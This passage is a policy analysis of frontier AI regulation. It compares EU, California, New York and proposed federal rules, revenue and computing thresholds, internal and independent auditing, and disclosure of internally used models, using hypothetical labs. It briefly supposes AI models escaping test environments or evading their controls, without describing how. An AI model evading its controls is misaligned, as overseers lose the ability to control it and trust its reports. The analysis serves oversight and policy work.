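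The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

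### Minimum standards, pay and speed

| Rule | Whom it binds | Minimum or disclosure | Pay | Speed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody legally; six companies signed | A minimum structure, with standards that each company writes | Not covered | Not covered | An auditor the company hires, and its board |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly disclosure; a minimum for staff reporting | Not covered | No limit | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general can sue |
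| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed or used in the state | Disclosure | Not covered | No limit, but large developers must file a statement first | Financial regulator and attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code covers those that sign | Broad minimum duties and disclosure | Only through general wording on incentives | No common limit, but signatories hold back models whose risk they judge unacceptable | EU AI Office |

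None of these rules caps bonuses, requires deferred pay or makes companies disclose researchers' pay. The monitoring they require also differs from the monitoring by owners in Acharya and Volpin's model. An audit of Alder's test environments shows whether its models can escape them, but may show nothing about whether its chief executive is serving shareholders. The rules are therefore aimed at accidents, and any effect on rivals' pay would be incidental.

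These measures also do not remove the advantage of moving first. California requires a company to publish a report on a new model no later than its release, so Alder can publish the report and launch the model on the same day. The EU Code goes further, since signatories should not proceed while a model's risk is unacceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and pressure from rivals gives it a reason to make them lenient.

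### Whether federal law overrides the states

Both state laws still stood in early December 2026. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* notes that the order created no federal framework to replace those laws. The administration's campaign against state AI laws had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

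Only Congress could replace the state laws with a national standard. Broadband Breakfast describes a draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore have brought a fine of up to $30 million, more than the $6 million Alder might gain from an early release.

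A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, may leave more power with the states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would let California remain stricter. The earlier draft would have given developers a single set of rules, but its audit requirement and its freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

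### Revenue and computing thresholds

The American computing threshold is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, while the revenue threshold is a rough measure of which companies can afford to comply. A developer with little revenue can still be dangerous, and the revenue threshold then exempts it from the duties that matter most.

Suppose Cedar has raised $3 billion, has nothing on sale and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it makes the model available to others, it must publish a short transparency report. It must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general couldn't use them against Cedar if it broke the duties it does have. A better rule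 would apply the main safety duties to every developer above the computing threshold and vary only the paperwork and fees with revenue.

A company also doesn't count as large as soon as its revenue passes the threshold. If Cedar starts selling its model in January 2027 and passes $500 million in revenue by March, it won't count as large until January 2028. It can't avoid the threshold by splitting into two companies under common control, because the law adds their revenues together. It could postpone sales, but few companies would give up much revenue to avoid writing a framework. This threshold should therefore distort growth less than the Sarbanes-Oxley cutoff, which some listed companies stayed small to avoid.

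The computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the rental price halves, a company can reach the threshold for about $70 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's original bill also required training to have cost more than $100 million. That requirement would have excluded such a company.

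Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A company could then stay below 10^26 operations with a model as dangerous as those the law was written for. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and they required the Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, and revenue is much easier to verify than the amount of computing used in training.

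### What internal auditors could and couldn't find

The accord's internal team could work much like the audit function Gomez and colleagues propose. At Alder, it would first agree on a yearly plan with the board committee, focusing on the controls whose failure would do the most harm. To check release approvals, it would list every model that staff had released or begun using internally and compare each model's approval date with the date of its safety tests. It might also try to defeat a control, for example by requesting access to a model its members had no right to use. It would report each failure to the committee with a deadline for repair, then check whether the repair worked.

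Alder makes few enough major releases for auditors to examine them all, but they can't examine every internal experiment. If staff bypassed the rules in 1 percent of thousands of experiments, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40 percent chance of including a violation, and a sample of 300 about a 95 percent chance. Auditors would still need records that showed the violation, and people who evade a control may not keep them.

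A harder limit is that an audit compares what the company did with what it had said it would do. Auditors can discover that Alder's safety committee never saw the worrying test results. But if the committee saw them and approved the March release anyway, the audit may find nothing wrong, because the company followed its procedure even if the decision was reckless.

The accord also asks the internal team to make sure problems get fixed, which could weaken the team as a check. If the team redesigns a faulty control, it will later have to judge its own design. Alder could avoid this by having managers make the repair and the team only test it. The team's head would also need protection from managers, such as a rule that only the board committee could dismiss that person or set their pay.

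### The dispute over independent auditors

Companies can satisfy the accord's third layer with an "auditor or evaluator", although these are different jobs. An evaluator might test whether Alder's model can hack into a network without asking who approved its release, while an auditor might trace every approval but be unable to judge the quality of the hacking test. In an opinion article in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that credible assessments need both kinds of expertise.

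Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define independence. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the firm's task so narrowly that the report left out the worst risks. Customers might then take a favourable result as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter standards could bring it business and exclude competitors. But the gaps are real, since the National Law Review lists most of them too.

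According to Eastland, Trump administration officials doubted the independence of many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Evaluators who want development to slow down may be too severe, just as commercial auditors who want another contract may be too lenient. Publishing test methods would help with both problems because other experts could then check the results.

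California has gone furthest towards a legal definition. AB 1405, one of its two new laws on AI auditors, bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from accepting a job if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. For 12 months after leaving a developer, an auditor's employee can't audit matters for which they had material responsibility there. Each audit report must state its scope and limitations and whether the developer followed its own safety standards. These requirements deal with most of Desai's examples.

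However, these rules come late for the accord. California's registry of auditors is due to open in 2027, and auditors don't have to register until January 1, 2029, more than two years after the six companies are supposed to have hired theirs. The rules also cover only audits of controls that state law requires. No developer has to commission an audit, but the companion law, SB 813, gives developers a reason to, because it makes having had an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. That could encourage careful audits, or it could lead companies to look for a lenient auditor.

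One of the laws' sponsors said that the industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor still has some influence over the audit's findings. A regulator could reduce that influence by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. This would be a modest change in New York, which will charge large developers for the cost of its own oversight office.

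The board committee has the same problem. Musk can elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, so members of an "independent" committee there would owe their seats to the person whose decisions they review. An auditor's warning about an unsafe release would reach the committee, but the accord doesn't require the committee to delay the release.

### Models that never leave the company

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to others, so a model that Alder uses only internally doesn't trigger a public transparency report. If Alder is a large developer, its framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and it must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. Both states exempt these summaries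 from public-records laws.

In Gan's calibration, a lab at full speed passes through the more dangerous half of the capability scale in about three months, so a quarterly summary might arrive after most of the danger had built up. A duty to report when a model reaches a specified capability would be more useful than a duty to report on a fixed timetable.

Alder could safely publish more than the laws require. It could disclose whether it was using a model more capable than any it sold, what sort of work the model did, whether outsiders had tested it, and whether it had ever evaded its controls. Test scores and the share of research the model did are more sensitive, because they would show Birch how far ahead Alder was. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Lau and colleagues describe would require developers to make disclosures and undergo audits when AI systems help build new models with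 little human involvement.

Confidential reports protect Alder's secrets, but they can't assure Birch that Alder is keeping to a safe pace. An outside inspector could publicly confirm that it is, but none of the current rules sets a pace to check.

### Evidence of compliance so far

In early December 2026, the accord's earliest deadline was still weeks away, so nobody could have missed one yet. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the most visible sign of compliance was that companies were publishing frameworks. This is weak evidence of the law's effect because, according to the law's preamble, the major developers were already doing so voluntarily.

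The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still graded those frameworks very differently after SB 53 took effect. This spread suggests that requiring developers to write a framework had not brought weaker developers up to the level of stronger ones. A low grade doesn't prove a violation, because the law sets no minimum quality and the reviewers used their own criteria.

It is much harder to see whether companies follow their frameworks. Incident reports and reports from employees are confidential, and the first annual summaries of them aren't due until 2027, or 2028 for incidents in New York. California's summaries will combine reports from different companies and leave out names, so readers won't be able to compare developers. A low number of reported incidents could mean that developers were careful, that few failures met the narrow definition, or that companies didn't report the incidents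 they had.
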